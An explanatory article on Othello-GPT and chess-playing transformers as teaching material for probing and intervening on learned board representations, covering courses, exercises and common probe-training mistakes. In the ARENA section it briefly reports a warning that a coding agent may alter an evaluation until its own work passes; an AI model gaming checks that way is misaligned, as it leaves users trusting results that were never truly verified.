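# Othello and chess transformers as teaching material for probing learned world models

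## Othello, chess and transformers trained on lists of moves

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that continues games of Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it only on lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to choose legal moves almost every time, and the researchers could work out from the numbers inside the network which discs stood on which squares. Other researchers have since built similar networks that continue games of chess. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what happens inside trained networks, now experiment on both kinds of model, and interpretability courses use them to teach students to read and change a network's internal state.

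The network is a transformer, the design behind large language models, and the 2022 paper began from a debate about what those models learn. A language model is trained to predict the next word. Some researchers hold that this can only produce "surface statistics", a long list of correlations that reflects nothing of the process behind the text. Others suspect that learning to predict well leads a model to form some internal representation of that process, often called a world model, though how much the term requires is in dispute. The question is hard to settle with ordinary text because nobody can write down everything about the situation a text describes. An Othello board has only 64 squares, so its state is easy to record in full. Li and colleagues therefore asked whether a network trained only on moves relies on correlations among them or forms some representation of the board.

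In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained transformers on chess games written as pairs of squares, so f1b5 moves the piece on f1 to b5. This notation let them test a network by giving it half a move. After a few opening moves, they entered f1, where a bishop stood, and checked whether the next output was a square the bishop could reach. An answer of g1 suggests that the network is tracking the wrong piece on f1, since bishops can't move sideways, while g2 suggests that it has failed to track the pawn there. With enough training games, the answers were highly accurate. This evidence came only from outputs, and Li and colleagues, who name the chess work as a major motivation, set out to examine the internal numbers as well.

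### The rules, and why the moves fix the board

In Othello, black and white take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and black starts. Four discs fill the centre at the start, which leaves 60 squares to play on. A move is legal only if the new disc and another disc of the same colour enclose an unbroken line of opposing discs along a row, column or diagonal. The player then flips the enclosed discs to their own colour. A player with no legal move passes. The game ends when neither player can move, and whoever has more discs wins.

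In his Gradient essay *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, Kenneth Li, the paper's first author, gives E3, D3, C4 as an example of how a game begins. Here is the board after each move.

| Move | Disc flipped | Black discs | White discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | D4, E5 | D5, E4 |
| Black E3 | E4 | D4, E3, E4, E5 | D5 |
| White D3 | D4 | E3, E4, E5 | D3, D4, D5 |
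| Black C4 | D4 | C4, D4, E3, E4, E5 | D3, D5 |

White's legal moves are now B3, B5, F3 and F5. The disc on D4 has changed colour twice in three moves, but D4 can never appear in the list of moves because nobody can play on a centre square.

The list fixes the board all the same. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, a study of networks trained on several Othello-like games at once, define a game by a starting board $B_0$, a rule $V$ that gives the legal moves on any board, and a rule $U$ that gives the board that results from a move. The board after move $m_k$ is then

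$$B_k = U(m_k, B_{k-1}),$$

and anyone who starts from $B_0$ and applies $U$ once per move arrives at exactly one board. (The notation leaves the player to move implicit. A program has to keep track of it, but it needs no extra information, since the board itself shows when a player must pass.) The reverse does not hold: the same moves in a different order can lead to the same board.

Some of Othello's rules are much harder for a network to apply than others. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, split legality into three conditions: the square is empty, the disc flanks opposing discs, and it is that player's turn. Apart from the four centre squares, which are always full, a program can check the first condition by looking for the square earlier in the list. The flanking condition depends on the current colours of discs that may have flipped several times since they were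 placed. Li and colleagues chose Othello because its rules are simpler than those of chess, but Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who re-examined the network, thinks the board is harder to track than in chess because one move can recolour discs far away (*Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*).

### From a list of moves to a prediction

A transformer takes its input as tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary. Li and colleagues gave each of the 60 playable squares its own token. The tokens are index numbers. A4 is the 4th token and H6 the 58th, and the numbering doesn't show that C4 lies next to B4. The numbering skips the four centre squares, so a student who numbers the squares from 1 to 64 will feed in the wrong move for every square after D3. Nanda's version of the vocabulary also has a 61st token, numbered 0, for a pass.

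The network first replaces each token with a vector of 512 numbers, its embedding. These numbers start out random and change during training. The vector then goes through eight layers, each of which does two jobs. Its attention heads bring in information from earlier moves, while a mask blocks later ones, since otherwise the network could copy the answer. After that a small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each move's vector separately. Both jobs add their result to the vector and leave the old contents in the sum. In the notation of Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, lightly adapted, the vector $x$ at move $t$ and layer $l$ changes like this:

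$$x_t^{l,\mathrm{mid}} = x_t^{l} + \sum_{h=1}^{8} \mathrm{Att}_h^{l}(x_{\le t}^{l}), \qquad x_t^{l+1} = x_t^{l,\mathrm{mid}} + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(x_t^{l,\mathrm{mid}})$$

This running sum is called the residual stream. Its vector at one layer and one move is an activation, so a full game of 59 input moves gives 8 × 59 activations, one for each move after each of the 8 layers. After the last layer, a final linear step called the unembedding turns each vector into one score per token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

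Training compares the network's predicted probabilities with the move actually played next. If the network gave that move probability $p$, the loss is $-\log p$, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. This is done for every position in the game at once, with the network taking in 59 moves and predicting the move after each one. When the training games are random, every legal move is equally likely, so splitting the probability evenly among the legal moves gives the lowest average loss. After E3, D3, C4, the ideal output gives B3, B5, F3 and F5 a probability of one quarter each. A student who runs those three tokens through the trained network and prints the log-probabilities should see four values near −1.4 and the rest far below. It is easy to be off by one when reading the output, because the third row predicts the fourth move, which is white's. In the games that Nanda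 inspected, where more moves were legal, the log-probabilities clustered around −2 for legal moves and −11 for illegal ones.

This loss does not refer to the board, but the board matters because legal moves depend on it, sometimes on only part of it. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) focuses on squares whose contents don't affect the next set of legal moves, so predicting the next move does not directly require the network to represent them.

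Work on these networks relies on two tools, probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as the contents of square D4, from the activations of a network whose own weights stay fixed. An intervention changes an activation while the network runs, to test whether the output changes as predicted. Li's essay illustrates both with a parable. A crow outside a window hears two friends call out their Othello moves and starts calling legal moves of its own. One friend then finds birdseed on the sill, laid out like the current position, which corresponds to a successful probe. The other rearranges the seeds, and the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement, which corresponds to a successful intervention.

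### The two versions and how often they err

Othello-GPT has eight layers with eight attention heads each and, according to Cao and colleagues, 25.3 million parameters. Li and colleagues trained two versions. For the championship version, they collected human games from two online archives, 7,605 from one and 132,921 from the other, and held out a fifth for validation. The synthetic version used 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves, nearly 180 times as many as remained for training the championship version. Neither version is rewarded for winning, but the championship version learns to imitate people who were trying to win.

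The paper describes the random games as a uniform sample of the leaves of the game tree, that is, of complete games, but Nanda describes a uniform choice among the legal moves at each step. These distributions differ because sampling complete games uniformly favours moves that leave more possible continuations. Nanda saw nearly equal log-probabilities on legal moves, which fits his description better.

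Li and colleagues checked whether the network's most probable next move was legal at each step of the validation games. The top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the synthetic version, 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. Over the 59 predictions of a full game, that is about one illegal top prediction in every 170 games for the synthetic version and three per game for the championship version. The championship version was trained on far less data, and its training games seldom include legal but weak moves, so the reason for the gap is unclear. Most later work uses the synthetic version, which is usually what "Othello-GPT" means without further qualification.

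Checking only the first choice is a lenient test. Cao and colleagues added up all the probability that the network puts on illegal moves, averaged over 1,000 games, and found that it grows as the game goes on and reaches 7.1% at move 58. A student who samples moves from the network's probabilities, instead of taking the top one, will therefore meet illegal moves late in the game and may wrongly conclude that something has broken. Chawla and colleagues use a stricter score that takes in the whole distribution:

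$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, U)}$$

Here $P$ is the true distribution of next moves, $Q$ is the network's, and $U$ gives every move equal probability, whether legal or not. (This $U$ is not the update rule above.) $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. A perfect network scores 1, and one that gives every move equal probability scores 0. Their own network, which had the same architecture and was trained on 20 million games of ordinary Othello, scored 0.995.

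The basic result also seems easy to reproduce. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models on the task, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and concluded that they learn to play. In *othello gpt 0*, alfredclwong (2025), a blogger on a first interpretability project, shrank the board to 6 by 6 and trained a network of 6 million parameters on 2 million games. The network's first choice was reportedly illegal 0.03% of the time. The post also reports a rate of 1.4% for the worst position, the 27th move, which is hard to reconcile with so low an average over some thirty positions. The pattern is still plausible, with no errors in the first eleven moves, more later, and none on the last move, when only one square is left.

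### The test against memorisation

Li and colleagues argue that the network cannot achieve such low error rates by recalling whole games from training. The size of the Othello game tree, estimated at about $10^{58}$, already makes this unlikely, but they also tested it directly. Black has four possible first moves, C5, D6, E3 and F4, and by symmetry each leads to exactly a quarter of the tree. They trained the network instead on another 20 million generated games, none of which began with C5. Its error rate was 0.02%, although it had seen none of the test sequences in training. They acknowledge that some boards from the missing quarter can still arise through a different order of moves, but the network receives only moves, not board positions.

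That seems to be convincing evidence against a look-up table of games, but much weaker evidence against subtler surface statistics. A network could, for example, combine hundreds of partial regularities about which squares tend to become playable after which others, and many of these would still hold in games that begin with C5. The error rate alone cannot distinguish such a network from one that tracks every disc, which is why it helps to look inside the network.

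### Why such a network suits a class

A short Othello program can compute the correct contents of all 64 squares after every move, for as many games as a student generates, so students can spot a wrong reading of the network immediately. Most interpretability work has no such answer key. The program also lists the legal moves on any altered board, so students can check whether an intervention worked. Nanda similarly argues for studying the model because the task has a known solution but is complex enough that researchers could not tell in advance how the network would solve it.

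Students need little computing power to work with these models. Both versions of Othello-GPT can be downloaded from Nanda's Hugging Face page, *Othello-GPT-Transformer-Lens*, at 101 MB each, about the size of 25.3 million parameters at four bytes apiece. Adam Karvonen's code for probing chess networks, *chess llm interpretability*, can also train probes on Othello-GPT. According to its notes, every experiment runs in less than 1 GB of graphics memory, and training probes on an eight-layer network takes about ten minutes on an RTX 3050, a modest consumer card. Students with weaker hardware can use a smaller network. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* that even a network with one layer and one attention head plays Othello relatively well.

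## Which courses use these models and what students are asked to do

Much of the practical material on Othello-GPT is based on a notebook (a document that mixes text with runnable code) that Neel Nanda released in February 2023. ARENA, which trains engineers for AI safety research, has a set of exercises on the model, and university students have studied it in seminars and their own projects. Few courses seem to require students to study the model. ARENA lists its Othello-GPT exercises as optional, and its main exercises on probing use language models instead.

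### Nanda's notebook

The code for the 2022 paper covers training, probing and intervening, and builds on minGPT, Andrej Karpathy's compact transformer implementation. On 13 February 2023, the code's maintainer, likenneth, announced in *Othello World* that Nanda had released a version for TransformerLens. This Python library names the places inside a transformer and lets a student record or change the activation at any of them. For example, `hook_resid_post` refers to the residual stream at the end of a layer, so a student can access that activation without rewriting the network's code.

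Nanda spent about 20 hours on the project and published the notebook for others to build on. It is a record of research rather than coursework, so it has no blanks to fill in. It comes with the trained network, a trained linear probe and 50 test games, so a student can read the board state from the network's activations before writing any code, then use the same probe to intervene on them. Nanda also listed open questions for readers who want to continue the work.

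A good first exercise is to follow one square through one game. In the first of the 50 games, B3 is the 30th move. The student records the probe's score for "B3 is empty" after every move and plots one line per layer. The score should be high until B3 is played and low afterward, and the drop should already appear in the first layer's line.

Students can easily miscount moves and layers. Python counts from zero, so the 30th move has index 29, and TransformerLens numbers the eight layers from 0 to 7. Other material on the model numbers the layers inconsistently. *othello-gpt-probing*, a set of scripts for training probes at a chosen place in the network, describes layer 6 as the sixth layer, though in TransformerLens it is the seventh. likenneth links to a page about a neuron in "layer 8", which exists only if the layers are numbered from 1. A student who compares results from two of these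 sources may unknowingly be looking at neighbouring layers.

A subtler mistake comes from the order in which the squares are numbered. In the slides *Othello-GPT*, Tapken (2024) turns the moves E3 and D3 into the tokens 33 and 27, which is right if the squares are numbered A1, A2, A3 and so on, starting at 1 and skipping the four centre squares. alfredclwong numbers them A1, B1, C1 and so on, starting at 0. If a student corrects for the different starting number but not the different order, every move is reflected across the diagonal from A1 to H8, so E3 becomes C5 and D3 becomes C4. The opening position looks the same after this reflection, so the mirrored game is also legal and the network still predicts legal moves as accurately as before. The mistake shows up only when the student compares the board from the probe with the real one. A quick way to check is to play E3 alone and see whether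 the new disc appears on E3 or C5.

Other programmers soon built on the notebook. Apart Research's *OthelloScope* is a website for browsing the neurons in the network's MLPs, and it uses the linear probe to help find the positions that activate each neuron most. The first challenge it lists is getting Othello-GPT to work at all. The notebook also served as a reference for *chess llm interpretability*, which probes chess networks.

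Some of this later code leaves students very little to write. With *othello-gpt-probing*, setup takes about 15 minutes and converting the data another 10. The student then either submits a ready-made job to a computing cluster or sets two options, the layer and the place within it, and waits for a trained probe. This would suit a lecturer who wants results from every layer by the next class. It is less useful for learning how a probe works, because the student chooses at most those two options, and everything else, including how the squares are labelled, is already set in the scripts.

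### The OthelloGPT set in ARENA

Callum McDougall created the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), whose core is an in-person course of four to five weeks that ends with a project of the participant's choice. The organisers had run it eight times by August 2026, according to *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (Kaieda, 2026), an unofficial account by someone working through the material alone. All the exercises are free online. ARENA says it published them because it had far more applicants than places. It also runs a Slack group where people can find study partners and work at their own pace.

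The curriculum has 33 sets of exercises in five chapters. The longest chapter, on interpreting transformers, has twelve sets, including OthelloGPT (1.5.3). OthelloGPT is grouped with sets on three other small models, which classify strings of brackets, add numbers and compress lists of features. The Linear Probes set is in a different group, at 1.3.1.

ARENA doesn't make it entirely clear whether students have to do the Othello set. Its notes on GitHub describe everything in the chapter after the first two sets as optional, but Kaieda points out that the official website makes no such distinction and that the notes may be out of date. In practice, students can easily skip the set. Kaieda went from the introduction to interpretability straight to set 1.5.4 and planned to do 1.3.3 next. The unofficial course arena-in-12-weeks, which is built on ARENA's notebooks, assigns the three neighbouring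 sets on its page *Understanding models trained on small tasks* and offers OthelloGPT only as one of several extras for students with time left over.

The first two sets in the chapter are still the natural preparation. In 1.1 students write a transformer from scratch, and in 1.2 they learn to examine attention heads. They also need Python, some linear algebra and above all practice with PyTorch tensors, the arrays of numbers that hold a network's activations. Kaieda mostly got stuck on the shapes of these arrays, rarely on the mathematics.

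Reading a board from Othello-GPT shows why shapes matter. For 50 games of 59 moves, the residual stream at one layer is an array of 50 × 59 × 512 numbers. A linear probe for the whole board has a weight for each of the 512 entries, each of the 8 × 8 squares and each of the three possible contents, so its shape is 512 × 8 × 8 × 3. In the notation that ARENA's exercises use heavily, where each letter names one dimension, the multiplication is

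$$\texttt{einsum("g m d, d r c k -> g m r c k")}$$

with $g$ for games, $m$ for moves, $d$ for the 512 entries, $r$ and $c$ for rows and columns, and $k$ for the contents. The letter $d$ is missing on the right because the operation sums over it. The result has the shape 50 × 59 × 8 × 8 × 3, and picking the highest of the three scores at each square gives 188,800 readings. If the student swaps $r$ and $c$ on the right, the code still runs, since both dimensions have length 8, and every board comes out mirrored.

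ARENA suggests Google Colab, which runs notebooks in a browser, to anyone who wants to avoid installing software. It links two Colab notebooks for each day's exercises. Kaieda worked on a Mac and found that an ordinary processor was fast enough for the smallest models. Updating the course files overwrites any answers in the original notebooks, so students who download them should work on a copy. For lecturers who want to reuse the exercises, Kaieda advises against republishing ARENA's code or solutions because the repository has no explicit licence.

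### What Othello adds to the other small models

The exercise sets around OthelloGPT all use tasks where students know the right answers in advance. They differ in how much of the network's internal computation students can check against those answers.

| Model | Task | What students know exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket classifier, 3 layers | Decide whether a string of brackets balances | The rule, and the running count of open brackets |
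| Modular addition, 1 layer | Add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113 | The answer for all 12,769 pairs |
| Superposition model | Compress a list of features and rebuild it | Which features exist and how often each is active |
| Othello-GPT, 8 layers | Predict a legal next move | The contents of 64 squares after every move |

The bracket classifier is the closest to Othello. Its training labels are only "balanced" or "unbalanced", but a person would solve the task by keeping a count, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket. The string `)(()()` ends on zero but is still invalid because the count falls below zero at the first character. Students look for something like this count inside the network, just as they look for the board inside Othello-GPT. The count is a single number, whereas an Othello board has 64 squares, several of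 which can change with each move. Othello-GPT is also a much larger network, with 512 numbers in its residual stream compared with the bracket classifier's 56, so it is probably better practice for work on language models but less suitable as a first exercise.

arena-in-12-weeks asks students to make a table with one row for each model. They record what the model does, how they think it does it, which measurement supports the idea, which intervention or control tests it, and what the evidence leaves open. For Othello-GPT, the behaviour would be choosing legal moves, and the proposed mechanism would start with the network storing the board in its activations. A probe's accuracy would be the supporting measurement, and changing one disc would be the intervention. Students are most likely to skimp on the last column. A successful edit shows that the network uses the stored disc in that position,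 but the network may also have other routes to the same move.

### How ARENA turns research into exercises

*New ARENA material*, which announced eight new exercise sets in early 2026, explains how its author designs them. Each set contains one or two days of work and usually starts from a published result. The designer then decides what students should build themselves and what they should be given.

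Two of the new exercise sets differ in how much code students write and when. One covers activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another network's activations. It mostly guides students through a published demonstration notebook from the original research, but in an added task they write the function that runs the oracle, starting from little more than the model itself. The other covers attribution graphs, which map how a network's internal features affect one another. Students first write all the code to compute a graph and remove its less important parts, then use the library that does this for them.

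A teacher who starts from Nanda's notebook has the same choice. Students who receive the trained probe can start editing boards on the first day. But that probe labels discs as the current player's or the opponent's, not as black or white, and this labelling determines whether a linear probe can read the board well. Students who never train a probe may not notice that someone had to choose the labels. The attribution-graph order seems better here, with students training a probe first and then switching to the supplied one to save time.

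The announcement also emphasizes showing students how such work fails. In an exercise set on emergent misalignment, where narrow training makes a language model behave badly in general, students get a failed attempt to steer the model and have to explain why it failed. A class could do something similar with Othello-GPT by training linear probes to tell black discs from white ones, seeing them do badly, and trying to find out whether the fault lies in the network, the probe or the labels.

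Each notebook has explanations between the pieces of code, documented functions and tests of the functions that students write. Someone has also checked that the notebooks run. The author presents these as advantages over asking a coding assistant to replicate a paper. ARENA used to advise students to work without such assistants, but the 2026 announcement leans towards using them to go faster, with students completing by hand only the exercises that seem worth it. It also warns that a coding agent which keeps revising its work may change the evaluation until its work passes. With Othello-GPT, comparing the results with a separate Othello program guards against this, provided the assistant didn't write that program too.

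Kaieda used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, throughout and found it most useful for asking why a solution was correct, which the notebooks' hints did not always explain. Passing a test doesn't show why a solution is correct either. In the Othello example above, a test that checked only the shape of the output would pass the mirrored board.

ARENA now teaches probing mainly through its new Linear Probes set. Students replicate *The Geometry of Truth*, in which Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements separate clearly in a language model's activations. They also replicate work on deception probes by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and then try other designs, such as probes that use attention. These exercises are closer to what safety researchers want from probes, but the answers are harder to check. A student can label a sentence true or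 false, but nobody has a program, like the one for Othello, that computes what a language model should represent as it reads each word.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of what students learn from the Othello exercises. ARENA lists former participants who went on to Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, but it had selected them from a large pool of applicants, so one can infer little about the teaching from their careers, and nothing about a single optional exercise set.

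### University courses

At Heidelberg, Othello-GPT has been a research result for students to discuss. Lars Tapken presented it on 7 November 2024 in a computational linguistics seminar on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's computations. The slides follow the order of the discoveries. Linear probes perform poorly at classifying squares as black, white or empty, while nonlinear probes perform well, so Tapken first concludes that any internal board "does not have a simple linear form". Tapken then warns that correlation is not causation and turns to interventions. Next, Tapken points out a flaw: the players alternate, so the colour of the disc to be placed depends on whether the move number is odd or even. When the squares are labelled mine, yours and empty instead, linear probes work, and adding a vector is enough to edit the board.

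This order shows the audience how a reasonable conclusion drawn from good data turned out to be wrong because of a choice of labels that nobody had thought to question. A student who starts with Nanda's probe, the final result, gets the right answer at once and may miss this.

Tapken admits to a bias towards the view that language models "simply use heuristics", and ends still somewhat sceptical. One complaint is that the researchers rely too much on error rates. Tapken suggests comparing whole sets of moves, for instance with the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of moves that two sets share by the number that appear in either:

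$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

After E3, D3, C4 the legal moves are B3, B5, F3 and F5. Suppose the network's four most probable moves were B3, B5, F3 and F6, in that order. Its top prediction would be legal, so its error would be zero, but the predicted and legal sets share three of five distinct moves, so the Jaccard similarity would be 0.6. A student can add this measure to an existing notebook in a few lines, but has to decide how many predictions to count. The simplest rule is to count as many as there are legal moves, but this gives the network the number of legal moves, which it would otherwise have to compute.

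Tapken also asks in the slides whether the network represents the four centre squares differently, which would make a good short exercise. Since these squares are always full, a probe trained on them gets no examples of "empty". Its score for an empty D4 is therefore meaningless, and a student who tries to erase the disc on D4 by pushing towards "empty" has no good reason to expect a sensible result. The discussion questions at the end include how to handle probe data in which some contents of a square are much rarer than others, how to choose which neurons to switch off, and what an equivalent intervention would look like outside a game.

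Amsterdam's course for the first semester of 2025/26, worth 6 European credits, gives more time to practical work. Carcassi's *Mechanistic interpretability for uncovering world models* describes a first week of lectures and student presentations of papers, followed by group projects. Each group uses existing libraries to study the same model with techniques such as activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a network into another to see what changes. Unlike ARENA's students, they don't build the tools, and they can compare findings across groups because they share a model. For example, one group might locate a feature with an autoencoder (a second network that breaks activations down into simpler parts), and another could check whether patching the same place has the expected effect.

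Probing can also be taught without a game. David Bau, a co-author of the 2022 Othello paper, leads a research group at Northeastern University, Bau Lab, whose teaching notes treat probing as a general method. The notes prefer linear probes because a flexible probe may memorise its training data instead of finding a property that the network represents. They also cover amnesic probing, which removes a property from the activations to test whether the network needed it. Students who have learned to prefer linear probes before they study Othello-GPT will find the original result awkward, because the flexible probe was the one that worked. They have to decide whether the network stores the board in a complicated form or the probe computes part of the board state itself.

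Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* are monthly puzzles inspired by ARENA's. Solvers receive a small trained network and a starter notebook, and have to find out how the network does its task. One network counts the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten, and another finds the largest number in a list. These problems are smaller than Othello, but the solver has to propose the whole algorithm, while an Othello student usually begins with a good idea of what to look for.

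### Projects by students and beginners

Othello-GPT has probably been used more in student research than in compulsory classes. Some of these projects start by replicating known results. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024), a report for the University of Chicago's XLab, rebuilt the linear probes and used their directions to edit the network's representation of the board. The edited network's moves matched the new position almost perfectly, which gave the project a tested starting point for a new technique. Starting with a replication is sensible for students who have only a few weeks, because a failure usually indicates a bug they can look for, and they have working tools once the replication succeeds.

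At Harvard, Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang used two approaches in their project. They first decided what a reasonable internal picture of the game would contain and looked for it in the activations, using methods close to those of the original paper. They then examined the network's circuits, the connected parts that carry out a computation, without assuming what the network should represent. The combination works well as an assignment because studying circuits can reveal features the student didn't think to label for a probe, and probing can help the student interpret circuits they might not otherwise understand.

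More advanced students have tried to explain how the network computes the board state. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* came out of the summer 2024 round of MATS, a research training programme in which Nanda supervises projects. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* began as a bachelor's thesis, which suggests that an undergraduate can work on open questions about this model in a single project. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a master's thesis at the University of California, Los Angeles, uses a 6-by-6 board and replaces parts of the network with more readable substitutes. With these substitutes, the network's predictions are 99.3 to 99.6% accurate, compared with 99.62% for the original.

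alfredclwong also chose the smaller board, and trained the network from scratch before probing it. That takes longer than downloading Nanda's version, and the beginner has to write the game generator, the tokens, the training loop and the probe. In return, they can change any of these and train again, for example to see whether a network with fewer layers still keeps track of the board.

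## Training linear and nonlinear probes to read the board

*Probing* (2026), a set of course slides from Neural Mechanics, describes three steps for training a probe: defining a property with labelled examples, training the probe on half of them, and measuring its accuracy on the other half. For Othello-GPT, the property is the contents of a square, and an Othello program supplies the labels.

### From games to training examples

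The student first generates random legal games and runs them through the network with its weights frozen, saving the residual stream at one chosen layer after each move. Baldwin trained a linear probe for each layer on 10,000 games. At 59 activations per game, that is about 590,000 activations per layer, or 1.2 GB at four bytes per number. Nanda and colleagues had 3.5 million games for training. Storing one layer's activations for all of them would take more than 400 GB, so at that scale it is better to compute each batch during training and discard it afterwards. But their linear probes stopped improving after about 100,000 training samples.

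The student then saves the board after each move as 64 labels. Li and colleagues used the absolute encoding, which labels each square black, white or empty. After E3, D3, C4, for example, the student pairs the third activation with a board of five black discs, two white discs and 57 empty squares.

In *othello gpt 1*, the follow-up to the 6-by-6 project, Wong (2025) writes the data for one game as two matrices. The network's residual stream has 256 numbers, so the activations from a game of $P$ moves form a 256 × $P$ matrix. The labels form a 36 × $P$ matrix, with 0 for white, 1 for empty and 2 for black. Column 12 of both matrices must describe the same moment, just after the 12th move. Wong trains a separate probe for every layer and for the points inside each layer between the attention heads and the MLP, so a student can see which of the two made the board easier to read.

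### The two formulas

For an activation $x$, the linear probe for one square is

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx), \qquad W \in \mathbb{R}^{3 \times 512}.$$

Each row of $W$ holds the weights for one possible content of the square, so $Wx$ is a list of three scores. (Li and colleagues write the matrix transposed, as 512 × 3, and code often stores it that way.) Suppose the scores for D4 after E3, D3, C4 are 2 for black, 1 for white and 0 for empty. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. D4 is black, so the loss is $-\log 0.67$, or about 0.41, and gradient descent adjusts $W$ to reduce it. If the weights start near zero, the probe gives each content a probability of about one third, so the loss should start near 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3.

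This is ordinary logistic regression. Nanda trained his probes this way with AdamW, a standard optimiser, and had no trouble even though some squares had far more examples of one state than of another.

The linear probe has 3 × 512 = 1,536 weights per square and 98,304 for the whole board. The squares share no weights, so the student can train 64 small probes or one large array with the same result. The count slightly overstates what the probe can learn, because adding the same vector to all three rows of $W$ changes all three scores by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Two directions in the activation space, each the difference between two rows, are therefore enough to describe the probe for a square.

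The nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer with $H$ units:

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 x)), \qquad W_2 \in \mathbb{R}^{H \times 512},\quad W_1 \in \mathbb{R}^{3 \times H}.$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Without it, $W_1 W_2$ would collapse into a single matrix and the probe would be linear again. A small example shows what it adds. Suppose two entries of the activation, $a$ and $b$, are each 0 or 1, and a disc is black exactly when they differ. For any weighted sum $s(a,b) = ua + vb + c$,

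$$s(1,0) + s(0,1) = s(0,0) + s(1,1),$$

so $s$ can't be positive in both cases on the left and negative in both cases on the right. No linear probe can therefore separate them. Two hidden units are enough, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$ is 1 when the entries differ and 0 when they match.

The formula gives the nonlinear probe $512H + 3H = 515H$ weights per square. Li and colleagues don't state the value of $H$ behind their main results, but the example command in likenneth's instructions sets it to 64. That gives 32,960 weights per square, more than 21 times as many as the linear probe, or about 2.1 million for the whole board if each of the 64 squares has its own hidden layer. Baldwin instead describes the 2022 probe as having one hidden layer shared by all 64 squares. With 64 hidden units, that version would have 45,056 weights for the whole board, fewer than half as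 many as the linear probe. It could still detect combinations like the one above, which the linear probe can't, so the number of weights alone is a poor guide to a probe's power.

### Mistakes that still give a plausible score

A random split of saved positions can put move 30 of a game in the training set and move 31 of the same game in the test set. Most squares are the same after both moves, so a flexible probe may do well on move 31 partly by remembering move 30. Students should split by game instead. Games will still share some opening positions, because there are only four possible first moves and twelve possible pairs of first and second moves, but this affects very few of the 59 positions in a game.

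Li and colleagues randomly split activation-label pairs 80/20 into training and validation sets, which allows this leak. It probably made little difference to their results. Nanda and colleagues tested on 1,000 held-out games and report almost the same best accuracy for a nonlinear probe with the same labels. They used another 512 games to decide when to stop training. A student who tries eight layers and several hidden sizes should use a validation set like this to choose among them, and use the test games only for the final score.

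Misaligning the labels by one move is just as easy. An Othello program's list of boards usually starts with the opening position, but the network's first activation comes after the first move. If the student pairs the two lists from the top, every activation is matched with the board from before its move. Each move fills one square and flips at least one disc, so at least two of the 64 labels are out of date. A probe that read the current board perfectly would then score at most 96.9%, which still looks like a success. Training on the shifted labels also teaches the probe to predict the earlier board, which can hide the mistake further. The student can check the alignment by looking up the label of the square just played, which should never be "empty".

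Passes can also make the labels incorrect. A program that always alternates black and white will give the wrong colour to the first disc after a pass, and the boards that follow will be wrong too. Baldwin notes that passes occur particularly near the end of the game, so a student who checks only the first twenty moves may miss the problem.

The optimiser must update only the probe. If it also updates the network, the network will learn to store the board in whatever form the probe can read, and even a linear probe may approach a perfect score. Students who use the original code should also switch off dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training. Nanda reports that Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT with dropout, and leaving it on adds noise to every activation the student saves.

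### What the probes found in 2022

Li and colleagues trained both kinds of probe on the two versions of Othello-GPT and on a network with random weights. The table shows the percentage of squares each probe got right after each of the eight layers, calculated from the paper's error rates.

| Probe | Network | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Untrained | 73.3 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 72.0 | 71.7 | 71.5 | 71.3 | 71.1 |
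| Linear | Championship | 75.8 | 76.2 | 76.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 76.3 | 76.2 | 75.7 |
| Linear | Synthetic | 78.1 | 79.5 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 78.9 | 78.4 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
| Nonlinear | Untrained | 74.5 | 74.6 | 74.5 | 74.2 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 73.8 | 73.6 |
| Nonlinear | Championship | 87.2 | 89.7 | 90.5 | 90.6 | 90.2 | 89.5 | 88.6 | 87.6 |
| Nonlinear | Synthetic | 88.7 | 92.5 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 97.6 | 98.2 | 98.3 | 95.4 |

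The best linear probe gets about 13 of the 64 squares wrong on an average board, and the best nonlinear probe gets about one wrong. Standard deviations across repeated runs were at most 0.1 percentage points, so random variation in training the probes can't explain the gap.

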